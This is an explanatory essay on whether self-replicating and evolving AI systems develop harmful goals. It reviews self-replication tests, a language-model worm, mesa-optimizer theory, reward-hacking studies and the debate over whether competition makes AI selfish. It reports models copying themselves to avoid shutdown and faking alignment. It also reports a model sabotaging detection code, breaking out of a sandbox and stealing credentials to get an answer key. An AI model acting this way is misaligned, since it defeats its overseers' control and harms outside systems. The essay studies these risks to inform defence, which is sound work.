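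In that test, the researchers told the systems to copy themselves. They also report cases in which a system given a different task copied itself after finding signs that people intended to shut it down. These cases show that a system can copy itself without being told to, but not how often this would happen.

Air and colleagues at the safety group Palisade Research required models to break into the target as well. Their published success rates exclude runs in which the model refused, which makes a large difference for some models.

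| Model | What it installed | Success, excluding refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | A Qwen model | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A Qwen model | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| GPT-5 | A Qwen model | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | A Qwen model | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |

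Only the Qwen models replicated themselves. Their weights are open, so anyone can download and run them. Claude and GPT run on their developers' servers and had no access to their own weights, so the researchers gave them a Qwen model to install. The 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 is therefore evidence that it can break in and install software, not that it can copy itself.

The researchers also ran a chain of copies across four machines on three continents. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the first machine. It copied itself to the second, and each new copy then attacked the next machine. The last machine had a working copy after 2 hours and 41 minutes. Nobody intervened until the researchers stopped the chain.

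Every target had a single easy weakness and no further defences. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist who was not involved, compared such test environments to "soft jelly". He said that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would be very conspicuous.

Guan and colleagues built a worm around a language model that fits on one graphics processor and released it on a larger network of 33 isolated machines with common security weaknesses. In 15 seven-day runs, it spread to an average of 20.4 machines and produced up to seven generations of copies. Copies on small devices relied on a model running on a more powerful infected machine.

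The model worked out a separate attack for each machine, so patching one flaw wouldn't have stopped the worm. The model also exploited three flaws that became public only after its training ended. However, the researchers wrote the software that guided the model. They are withholding technical details to prevent misuse. When they released the preprint, it had not completed peer review, and outsiders could not yet reproduce the result.

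In October 2026, Anthropic reported a similar test with eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models could perform individual steps but not the whole sequence.

Gregory Kurtzer, who heads the software company CIQ, objected that Anthropic's own software launched the programs, that their instructions told them to spread, and that the target machines needed no password. *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026) reports that the researchers left out the step of breaking into a machine because earlier work had shown that small models could do it. That is a reasonable way to study the other steps, but success at separate steps doesn't show that one small model can do them all in sequence.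 The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that the tests also didn't show replication through commercial data centres.

### From one copy to a lineage

A system that can copy itself once may still die out. Its numbers grow only if the average copy makes more than one working copy before someone removes it. Air and colleagues tested later steps in a chain of copies with the larger Qwen model, and 9% of attempts succeeded at the second target and 6% at the third. At 6%, a copy has to try about 17 similar targets to leave one successor on average.

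A copy might manage 17 attempts if it runs unnoticed for weeks, but might not if defenders find it within hours. How long copies survive therefore matters as much as how often an attempt succeeds. *SOCK* (2025), another benchmark for self-replication, defines levels for both persistence and replication.

A lineage of programs can grow without evolving. In the chain across three continents, each machine received the same weights, software and prompt, so the last copy had no inherited advantage over the first. Guan's worm changed its attack from one machine to the next, but this is adaptation within a program's lifetime unless its copies inherit what worked. The number of machines and generations the worm reached can't show whether its copies inherited successful changes.

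Anthropic's researchers came closer to heritable variation when they had small models leave notes for later copies. Nolan reports that success at setting up a working model rose from 45% in the first generation to as high as 84% in later ones. *Anthropic предупреждает* describes this as simulated evolution, in which each copy passed on notes about which strategies had succeeded or failed. The notes were heritable and useful, but the improvement did not necessarily involve selection, because a single line of copies could improve in the same way if each copy added to the notes it received. The result also covers only one step of replication.

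Notes are much easier to change than weights. *personality self replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that text files totaling about 50 kilobytes define some current agents, which is two million times smaller than O'Reilly's 100 gigabytes. A language model could rewrite these files and still leave a working agent, which avoids the brittleness of machine code. But an agent that consists only of text needs a model to run it. If a company owns that model, it can cut off every copy of the agent at once. An agent that also carries open weights doesn't have this dependence.

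The AI systems in all these studies replicated in tests that researchers had set up. O'Reilly said that, as far as he knew, nobody had done this in the wild with locally run language models. The Financial Express article *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices* paraphrases Anthropic as saying that no fully autonomous "rogue replicator" exists today. Neither statement rules out an incident that nobody has noticed or made public. Still, the sources cited here document no case of an AI system sustaining a lineage with heritable variation outside a test, and how soon one might appear is disputed.

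### Limits on copying

Eiben and colleagues propose central robot factories, which would let people cap production and test each new robot before release. If a factory made ten robots a day and each lasted 100 days, the population could not exceed about 1,000. The cap would prevent the uncontrolled growth that the researchers compare to a plague of locusts. But the factories wouldn't change what selection favours, so the tests would still have to catch robots that had evolved to cut up tyres.

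Eiben and colleagues discuss several ways robots might escape these controls. They think it very unlikely that robots would find a way to reproduce outside the factory, and suggest controlling the supply of some essential component as a further precaution. They consider it more realistic that robots might stop sharing data about their operation, and propose a compulsory recorder like those in aircraft. Robots might also evolve to exploit people's emotions, which could make people reluctant to use the off switch.

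Central control suits robots better than software, because building a robot takes a factory, while copying a program takes only a computer that will run it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the outside software that tests and stores new agents serves as something like a central factory, but a worm spreading across other people's machines has nothing similar.

Rana and Singh propose checking whether an AI system, together with its surroundings, has five properties that would allow it to evolve. They did not apply the check to the systems below, but it distinguishes between them fairly well.

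| Property | Tierra | WannaCry | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creates copies or new instances by itself | Yes | Yes | Only when outside software starts a round |
| Passes on code, prompts, memories or tools | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Produces variation | Yes | Hardly any | Yes |
| Faces selection | Yes | Yes, from defenders | Yes, from a benchmark |
| Can act on the outside world | No | Yes | Only within its sandbox |

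An open-weight agent that spread across public networks and left notes for its copies could have all five properties. But the proposal sets no threshold for any of them. Many ordinary assistants save memories and compete for customers, so a regulator would need to decide which combinations require action.

Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools, modified models and the reward models used in training. If a developer found a dangerous fault in one agent, they could use the records to identify the descendants that might have inherited it. Ofria used similar records in Avida to find and delete fast copiers. But records alone do not stop copying, and someone who builds a worm from a downloaded model is unlikely to keep them.

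Their release thresholds would forbid agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision. Agents would run in sandboxes, with independent logs of risky actions and tests of whether they still shut down in unfamiliar conditions. These rules would mainly prevent an approved commercial agent from accidentally becoming an uncontrolled population. The rules depend on the sandboxes containing the agents and on the shutdown tests covering the situations the agents later meet.

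Each approved variant would also carry a signature that the developer could revoke. If a machine runs only signed agents, a variant that loses a safety restraint through an unapproved change can't run there, so selection preserves the restraint. But an attacker who controls a machine can turn off the signature check.

Anthropic and OpenAI have moved away from treating replication as a reason to hold back a release. Air and colleagues recount that Anthropic's policy originally listed autonomous replication among the capability thresholds that would trigger stricter safeguards. Anthropic reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, so it no longer determines whether the company can release a model.

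Stopping a worm that is already spreading requires measures on the machines and networks it uses. Manufacturers can stop shipping devices with default passwords, a practice British law already forbids. Internet providers can isolate infected networks, and *Anthropic предупреждает* reports that 92% of the Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked devices, was cleared in 14 days.

A clean-up that removed the same fraction of infected devices each day, and cleared 92% in 14 days, would shrink any worm that took longer than about 3.8 days to double. Anthropic expects a worm built on small models to double "every few days", so a clean-up at that rate might or might not be fast enough to shrink it. If the worm's copies also inherited notes on how to avoid removal, a clean-up that worked at first could become less effective with each generation.

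## Whether a selection rule becomes a goal

A worm whose copies inherited notes on avoiding removal would look as if it were trying to survive. Perhaps it would be, but selection would give the same result even if no copy had any aim, because the copies with the best notes would be the ones still running. The difference matters to defenders because a worm that is trying to survive may find a way round a new defence at once, rather than getting past it only when a copy happens to change in the right way.

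### Effects, functions and goals

An effect is anything a trait does. A trait's function is the effect that led selection to favour it. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. A new mutation can have an effect that helps a variant spread, but that effect is not a function until selection has favoured the mutation because of it. A goal, by contrast, is an outcome that the system itself represents and plans towards.

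Tierra's 22-instruction replicator has a short copying loop that lets it finish each copy sooner. The loop spread for that reason, so fast copying is the loop's function as well as its effect. But nothing in the 22 instructions represents speed or a number of offspring. If Ray had changed the settings to favour long programs, the replicator would have kept making 22-instruction copies until longer rivals crowded it out.

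The simulated robots that went dark near food are a harder case. The function of the darkness was to keep rivals away. To test whether this was also a robot's goal, an experimenter could surround the robot with others that flee from blue light. A robot with that goal would start to shine, while one with a fixed response to food would stay dark. These robots would probably have stayed dark, because their inputs fed straight into their outputs, which left them no way to compare two courses of action.

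*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) reserves the word "optimizer" for systems that search through possibilities using an objective they explicitly represent. A route planner easily qualifies, because it stores a destination, compares routes on a map, and picks another route when a road closes. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. On this definition, behaviour alone can't settle whether something is an optimizer, because the answer depends on how it works inside. The paper leaves open whether a system needs to search in order to have a coherent objective, and whether searching is enough.

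### Harm without a goal

More than two billion years ago, cyanobacteria spread because they could use sunlight to split water, which was available almost everywhere. Splitting water released oxygen as waste. The oxygen eventually built up in the atmosphere, and it was toxic to many of the microbes then alive. The bacteria had no goal, and releasing oxygen wasn't what helped them spread.

A self-copying program could do serious damage just by using up something people need. Boudry doubts that AI systems will develop selfish goals, but in *What Does AI Want?* he still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild, arguing that a virus can do great harm without wanting to kill anyone.

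A goal changes how a harmful program responds to countermeasures. In Avida, the fast-copying programs got past Ofria's filter only when a mutation happened to let them. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a system that searches for ways to reach a goal can adjust to a new situation immediately, while the process that selected it can only correct it afterwards.

### How selection could produce a different goal

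The argument that selection can produce a planner with the wrong goal has four premises.

1. Selection depends on how well a system performs in the conditions it meets, whatever produces the performance.
2. In some conditions, a system that plans performs better than one with fixed responses.
3. Systems that plan towards different outcomes can perform equally well in those conditions.
4. When conditions change, the outcomes can come apart, and each system goes on planning towards its own.

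If all four conditions hold, selection can produce a capable planner whose goal differs from the selection rule. Hubinger and colleagues call such a planner a mesa-optimizer and the selection rule the base objective.

They support the second premise with a small model. Suppose that selection can supply P bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates, and that the environment contains N kinds of situation, each needing a different response. Building a search that contributes x bits in every situation costs f(x). The rest of the budget goes on fixed responses, divided among the N kinds, so each situation receives

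(P − f(x)) / N + x

If P is 1,000 and each bit of search uses 10 of it, then with 5 kinds of situation, using all of P on fixed responses gives each situation 200 bits, while using it all on search gives each 100. With 100 kinds, fixed responses get only 10 bits each, while search still gives 100. In this example, planning does better than fixed responses once there are more than 10 kinds of situation.

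Hubinger and colleagues describe this as a toy model with questionable assumptions. The model also doesn't address whether selection can produce a planner. Selection usually works through small changes, so a half-built planner has to be useful already, or nearly so. In Avida, no population evolved EQU when the simpler functions earned no reward, and a planner is far more complicated than EQU.

For the third premise, the paper imagines an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same score there, so selection doesn't favor one over the other. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, the agent may walk straight to the red objects instead. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recalls a similar case from practice, in which an agent earned reward for collecting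 a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run to the right. That may have been a fixed habit and not a goal, so the example is better evidence that rewarding a score can produce the wrong behavior than that it can produce the wrong goal.

### People as the example

The human species is the standard example of all four premises. Eliezer Yudkowsky used it in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), which takes its title from a line by the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. A taste for sugar and fat led people to the scarcest foods they needed fifty thousand years ago, and now it leads them to ice cream. *Adaptation executors*, a short summary of the idea, points out that if taste buds pursued fitness, people with too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant.

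Taste buds have a function but no goal, so they illustrate only part of the argument. People do have goals. Evolution gave them hunger, and each person works out how to satisfy it, for instance by opening a fridge, the example in *Willpower, Human and Machine*. Contraception clearly shows that people's goals can differ from the selection rule. A couple who want sex but no children use their understanding of reproduction to prevent it. Contraception doesn't always mean fewer descendants, since parents may use it to space births, but many people use it to have no children at all.

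Hubinger and colleagues offer human evolution as an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, a proof that selection can produce minds whose goals differ from what it favours. A single case can't show how often this happens. Humans are also still evolving. People who want children will leave more descendants, so if that wish is partly heritable, human goals may move closer to what selection favours over many generations. A trained model whose weights stay fixed after release isn't corrected in this way.

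### Two replies

Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, disputes the comparison between evolution and AI training in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). The title refers to a predicted moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly outgrow whatever kept it safe. Pope argues that evolution changes the genome, which lays out a brain and determines what the brain finds rewarding. The brain then learns for decades, and most of what an adult wants comes from that learning. Gradient training, the usual way of training neural networks, directly adjusts the network's weights by calculating which small change to each one would improve the score. So a better comparison for training is what a person learns in one lifetime, and people generally come to like the things that have rewarded them.

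Hubinger and colleagues noted the same difference. Evolution selects DNA, which shapes the brain only indirectly. They thought this might favour brains that plan, because a short genome can describe a search method more easily than a long list of responses. Training that sets a network's weights directly lacks this pressure.

Pope's reply weakens the inference from contraception to trained models, but it doesn't apply to the maze, which involves no genome or brain. It also applies less well to the evolving agents described earlier. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, selection acts on tools and prompts, while the behaviour comes from a language model that selection doesn't change. This is closer to a genome shaping a brain than gradient training is. Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many systems as having this two-level form, in which a slow outer test, such as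 death or bankruptcy, constrains a faster inner process that may be optimizing for the wrong thing.

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) questions the assumption that a system trained by reward will adopt reward as its goal. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes rewarded actions more likely by strengthening whatever computations led to them. Suppose someone presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens computations about rubbish and bins, so the robot may never acquire a goal involving the button.

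Turner and Hubinger agree that a system's goal can differ from the rule that selected it, but they disagree about what to fear. If Turner is right, a robot that learns about the button won't necessarily start pressing it. Researchers can test whether trained models come to seek reward.

### What came with cheating

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic asked what else a model learns when training rewards it for cheating. Reward hacking is the usual name for score gaming by a trained model. The researchers showed a pretrained model ways to cheat on programming tests, either in its prompt or through additional training on synthetic documents. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning on real Anthropic coding tasks they knew were vulnerable. One trick was to end the program with a success signal before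 any test ran.

The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point, it began to do worse on tests of behaviour that the training had never rewarded. When the researchers asked about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about pretending to be aligned. When they had it work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. Safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved as an agent.

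The researchers had planted the knowledge and chosen vulnerable tasks, so these percentages don't estimate how often normal training goes wrong. But the model was rewarded only for passing tests, not for sabotage, and it still acquired a much broader disposition along with the trick.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail, and told the model about two ways to cheat. After training, they measured misalignment as the average of ten scores. One score came from a scenario where the model could use blackmail to stop people installing a system that would monitor it, and another from a scenario where it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where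 it never learned to.

Both teams also tried telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. One prompt read in part, "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". In Jose and Stastny's runs, models trained with these prompts still learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that had never cheated. The reward and the rewarded behaviour were the same with and without the prompts, so what the model became depended on what the cheating meant in context as well as on the selection rule.

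Jose and Stastny next tried supplying that context in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as helpful because it exposes faults that developers can fix. The model then described reward hacking favorably, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to reward hack, it became more misaligned than models that were not trained on the documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five comparison runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents made no difference, the chance of all four runs scoring higher than all five comparison runs would be 1 in 126. A model's statements about its values can therefore be a poor guide to how further training will change it.

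Other replications are less clear. Jose and Stastny cite one that found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts. Some models also learn to cheat without becoming broadly misaligned. After reinforcement learning on a varied set of vulnerable programming tasks, the open models gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 cheated often but scored near zero on almost all the tests that Anthropic had used. One possible but unconfirmed explanation is that learning many different tricks gave the models a set of techniques, whereas learning only one or two might have made cheating part of their character.

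### Models that do seek reward

A model can cheat without having reward as its goal. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped, out of habit, without considering what is rewarded. They count a model as reward-seeking only if its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the model's work.

To measure this, they trained two copies of a model on documents with opposite content. One copy read that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to write a repeated operation in Python, while another authority, such as the developer, prefers ordinary loops. The other copy read the reverse. If the first copy then used comprehensions in 80% of programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

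They measured the gap at several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning continued, while the influence of the other authorities stayed near zero. Late in training, the model's honesty also depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty. In another test, the model answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number and a stray piece of text mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones.

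This passes one of the tests for a goal, because the researchers changed only what the model believed about the route to reward, and its behaviour changed accordingly. It doesn't show whether the model sought the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. After Redwood Research trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to reward-hack, its gap on comprehensions rose from 33 points to 86. The gap changed far less in a similarly trained Kimi K2.5.

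In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew were vulnerable. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key, in one case after describing the target as real. It had never made an unauthorised attack in those tests before this training. It seemed aligned when there was no clear grader, so ordinary behavioural tests could easily have missed the problem.

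The difference between gpt-oss-120b and Kimi suggests that Turner's narrower point still holds, and reward doesn't automatically become the goal. But these results are evidence against the broader conclusion someone might draw from his argument, that trained models would not seek reward.

### Whether most goals lead to the same drives

Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a system with almost any goal would have reasons to behave dangerously. For example, a robot whose only goal is to win at chess has a reason to prevent anyone from turning it off, because it would then win no more games. It also has a reason to acquire more computing power, which would help it win, and to resist changes to its goal, which would make it stop trying to win. Omohundro calls these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless something counteracts them, even if nobody programs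 them or selects for them.

The argument holds only if the robot has a goal, understands that someone might turn it off, considers ways to prevent this, and expects to gain more from prevention than it gives up. Suppose the chance of being turned off is p, the robot would lose value V if that happened, and it would have to give up value c to prevent it. It then has a reason to resist only if pV is greater than c. V is very large for a robot that wants to win as many games as possible forever, but small for one that wants to win the current game and has nearly finished it.

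Boudry objects that people use the word "goal" both for the lasting drives of evolved creatures, which are bound up with a sense of self and an impulse to stay alive, and for the narrow, context-dependent targets of AI systems, which involve no self. He writes that a language model does nothing without a prompt, and that making it more capable won't give it a drive to dominate anyone. He accepts that natural selection in the wild could create such drives after millions of rounds of reproduction.

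He is right that capability alone supplies no drive, and Omohundro doesn't claim otherwise, since his argument starts from a system that already has a goal. They disagree about how much a narrow, temporary goal can lead to. Qi and colleagues' model partly supports each side. It stole credentials and took control of other machines because doing so helped it score well, as Omohundro would predict. But the researchers found no evidence of self-preservation, or of any interest in reward beyond the task. Because its goal ended with the task, the model had reasons to gather resources during the task but apparently none to keep running afterward.

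Boudry's account of deception is less convincing. He holds that real deception requires an interest, and that interests come from differential replication. On this view, a moth with misleading wing patterns deceives because the patterns help its genes spread. A language model only appears to deceive, because its future copies don't depend on fooling anyone. This defines deception by its function, which a moth's wing patterns can serve without the moth having a goal. But a model that plans to mislead its grader has a goal whether or not its lineage gains anything, and the lack of such a gain makes no difference to the people it misleads.

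### From training to evolution

Most of this evidence comes from gradient training, which has no population or offspring. It applies to evolution to the extent that the two processes are alike. Both favour whatever scores well under the test conditions, so neither can distinguish between two goals that score equally there. If gradient training that rewards passing tests can produce a model willing to attack other computers, selection among agents might do the same when the highest-scoring agents are those that cheat.

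However, the broad misalignment in these experiments probably doesn't carry over to every evolving program. Jose and Stastny think it arises because a language model has already learned from human writing to associate cheating with other bad behaviour. Tierra's programs weren't trained on human writing, so a parasite there could use another program's copying routine for a billion steps without becoming more likely to do anything else that people would call bad.

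The processes also differ in whether they favour staying in existence.

| | What changes | What that shapes | Does avoiding removal pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human evolution | The genome | A brain that goes on learning | Yes, if it leads to more descendants |
| Gradient training | A model's weights | The model's behaviour | Only if the reward depends on it |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Tools, prompts and code | How a fixed language model works | No, because the archive keeps every working agent |
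| A self-spreading agent with inherited notes | The notes | How a fixed language model acts | Yes |

A coding task doesn't normally reward a model for continuing to run after the task ends. The copies of the self-spreading agent in the last row, however, have to avoid removal to make more copies. The lack of self-preservation in Qi and colleagues' model is therefore weak evidence about that agent.

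Such an agent also wouldn't have to evolve the ability to plan, because the language model that runs it can already plan. Tierra's programs never came close to evolving that ability. Boudry's millions of rounds may be a fair guess for a lineage that starts from simple code, but an agent could inherit a line of text telling it to keep a spare copy somewhere safe. At first that line would be an ordinary instruction. If copies with the line outlasted those without it, the line's function would become survival, and every agent that read it and planned how to carry it out would also have survival as a goal.

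## Whether competition makes AI systems selfish

An agent that copies itself across the internet benefits directly from an instruction to avoid removal. Most AI systems spread instead because people buy them, download them or build new versions of them. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that competition will make these systems selfish too. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that this depends on who selects them. Since April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry have been arguing with Boudry about how long people will control that selection.

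### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes a four-step argument that starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection.

1. AI systems vary, later versions inherit traits from earlier ones, and some versions spread more than others.
2. Competition between companies and between countries leads people to adopt the most effective systems and to supervise them less. Human intentions then have less influence over which systems spread.
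3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, and AI development does not offer the conditions in which altruism evolves.
4. The most influential AI systems will therefore probably be selfish and have no motivation to cooperate with humans.

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps a system's own information spread, often at the expense of others. A lion that kills another male's cubs so that their mother will mate with him is selfish in this sense, even without malice. An AI system that takes over a task and leaves someone without a job is often selfish in the same way. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks wrote with two colleagues, also applies the word to AI systems that help people build more intelligent but less interpretable systems, because this reduces human control.

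Under such a broad definition, payroll software that replaces a clerk is selfish, even though nobody expects it to resist being switched off. Hendrycks also makes a much stronger prediction, that the most successful agents will deceive people, seek power and try to preserve themselves. To support that prediction, he has to show that these traits help a system spread even while people choose which systems to use.

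Hendrycks's main reason is that constraints put an agent at a disadvantage. He compares an agent that must never break the law with one that must only avoid getting caught, and he expects the second to do better because it has more options. Suppose that breaking a rule earns a profit of 10 and the fine is 50. Breaking it is then profitable on average if the chance of getting caught is below one in five. Above that, an agent that takes the risk loses money on average, and its owner has a reason to replace it. Whether selection favours the less constrained agent therefore depends on courts, regulators and customers. Hendrycks expects their supervision to weaken, because people who see a system work for months without needing correction will stop checking it.

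Helping can evolve between relatives, or between partners who meet again and can return a favour. Hendrycks expects neither kind of helping to protect people for long, partly because AI systems may eventually stop needing human help. An AI product that disappears when customers stop paying for it still depends on people, so this part of his argument applies much better to future systems than to present ones.

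### One model and thousands of modifiers

People modify and share open-weight models on the website Hugging Face. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models there and traced family trees in which people had made each new model by fine-tuning an older one (training it further on new data). Models in the same family tended to resemble each other, so traits pass from parent to child.

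Two models with the same parent, though, tended to be more like each other than like the parent, whereas random mutation would produce the opposite. Suppose a model has 100 yes-or-no traits and each child changes 10 of them at random. Each child differs from the parent in 10 traits, but the two children differ from each other in about 18. If people want similar things from the model, so that 8 of the 10 changes are the same in both children, the children differ from each other in only 4.

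Laufer and colleagues describe these mutations as fast and directed. They measured traits from the models' descriptions and other metadata, so their result is little evidence of how the models behave.

People also merge models, blending the weights of several into one. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) uses a data set of about 1.86 million models with 3.02 million recorded links between parents and children, some of which record merges. Because there are more links than models, many of these models probably have more than one parent.

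Hendrycks says AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions, and the open-weight model and its descendants clearly do. It is less clear whether selection among them favours selfishness.

### What the minimal conditions leave out

In *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet the conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs also meet the conditions, because they vary, they inherit their temperament, and some leave more puppies than others. Yet people have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient, and often kill a dog that attacks someone or stop it from breeding.

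Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks's argument relies on two meanings of "natural selection". When he shows that AI systems will undergo it, he uses a broad meaning that includes breeding by people. When he predicts selfishness, his examples are lions and parasites, which evolved without a breeder. In an appendix, he sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. They agree that the difference doesn't affect whether selection occurs, but think it greatly affects which traits selection favours. Hendrycks (2024) writes in a set of slides that "some amount of misalignment is inevitable given natural selection", but dogs are a counterexample if natural selection includes breeding by people.

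Boudry and Friederich use Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which evolution can be Darwinian to different degrees along several dimensions. The open-weight model differs from the clearest biological cases on most of these dimensions.

| Dimension | Clearest Darwinian cases | The open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Source of changes | Random mutation and recombination | People who want a particular result |
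| Size of changes | Mostly small | From light retraining to merging whole models |
| Inheritance | From a small number of parents | From parents, and from ideas and data borrowed across families |
| Reasons for success | Mostly the individual's own traits | Its traits, but perhaps also a famous developer's name |
| What selects | An environment without foresight | People choosing what to use and build on |

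A process can be less Darwinian in this sense and more dangerous, since directed changes could speed up harmful adaptation as easily as useful adaptation. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection "loses traction" when lineages borrow heavily from one another, but borrowing genes from other lineages helps bacteria become resistant to antibiotics without waiting for the right mutation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* makes this comparison and adds that a language model might work out which abilities it needs to survive, then find code that supplies them.

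The reassurance therefore has to come from selection, the last row of the table, and Boudry and Friederich do give it the most weight. They call AI systems domesticated because people control their reproduction by deciding which ones to develop, approve and release. They don't mean that domesticated systems are safe. An army that bred AI systems to kill would also have domesticated them, much as people bred some dogs to fight.

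Boudry and Friederich also consider an AI system that understands how people select it and hides its selfishness so that it will be selected. They reply that this assumes the selfishness that the argument was supposed to explain. The reply works against Hendrycks's evolutionary argument, but it offers little reassurance about AI in general. Qi and colleagues' model had no selfish ancestors, and it learned to attack other organisations' computers through training on flawed tasks. Boudry and Friederich accept that deceptive AI could cause a catastrophe in ways that involve no natural selection.

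### Markets and what buyers can see

Competition can produce results that no buyer or seller intended, so human choice does not guarantee a result people want. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power both became safer in competitive industries. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed serious security failures at the airline Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy.

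Boudry and Friederich make their conclusion depend on pressures like those in aviation, where passengers care about crashes, regulators set safety standards, and courts award damages. They acknowledge that AI has far more uses than a reactor, which makes its failures harder to list in advance, and that engineers understand it less well. They don't think either difference favours selfishness. But both make it harder for buyers to know what they are getting, and a recent experiment suggests that a lot can depend on whether they know.

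In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) created populations of 20 agents that all used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent tried the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and earned 100 units of currency for any answer.

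Each agent started with 1,000 units. In one market, agents lost 500 units for each wrong answer. In the other, they lost nothing for mistakes but one unit for each token, or small piece of text, that they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the software picked one of the five most profitable survivors, had the language model reword its prompt, and gave the new prompt to a replacement. In a control condition, the software removed two agents at random each round and chose at random which agents' prompts to reword.

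An agent could break even in the first market by getting 80% of its answers right, and in the second by using only 100 tokens per answer. At the start, agents got 37% right and used about 310 tokens per answer, so in either market the average agent lost more than 200 units a round and would have gone bankrupt in the fifth round. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| What the market penalised | Accuracy, first round to last | Tokens per answer, first round to last |
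|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Nothing (control) | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the market that charged for tokens, even though payment there did not depend on accuracy. The model does arithmetic better when it writes out its working, which uses tokens. Agents that used fewer tokens left more copies and tended to be less accurate, so average accuracy fell, as the Price equation predicts. One evolved prompt included the line "Silence is mandatory". The agents never learned the payment rule or how well they had done, so none of them could have planned this.

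Pilgrim and colleagues say that these cheap, useless agents resemble the selfish ones Hendrycks describes. They fit his broad definition, since they spread while giving customers wrong answers. But the experiment doesn't support his prediction that agents will seek power or preserve themselves. And in the market with fines for mistakes, competition produced accurate agents, as Boudry and Friederich would expect.

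In both markets, the researchers set the rules and their software did the copying, so this was breeding. It still damaged a trait nobody meant to change. The experiment used only one model and one kind of problem. Real customers would soon notice if nine in ten sums were wrong, but they might not notice a similar decline in legal or medical advice.

The people who modify the open-weight model could make the same mistake. Some quantize it, which means storing its weights less precisely so that it runs on a cheaper computer. They would notice at once if it stopped answering questions, but perhaps not if it became worse at refusing a rare and dangerous request. The versions that spread could then lose that ability without anyone choosing to remove it.

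### The breeder and ecosystem scenarios

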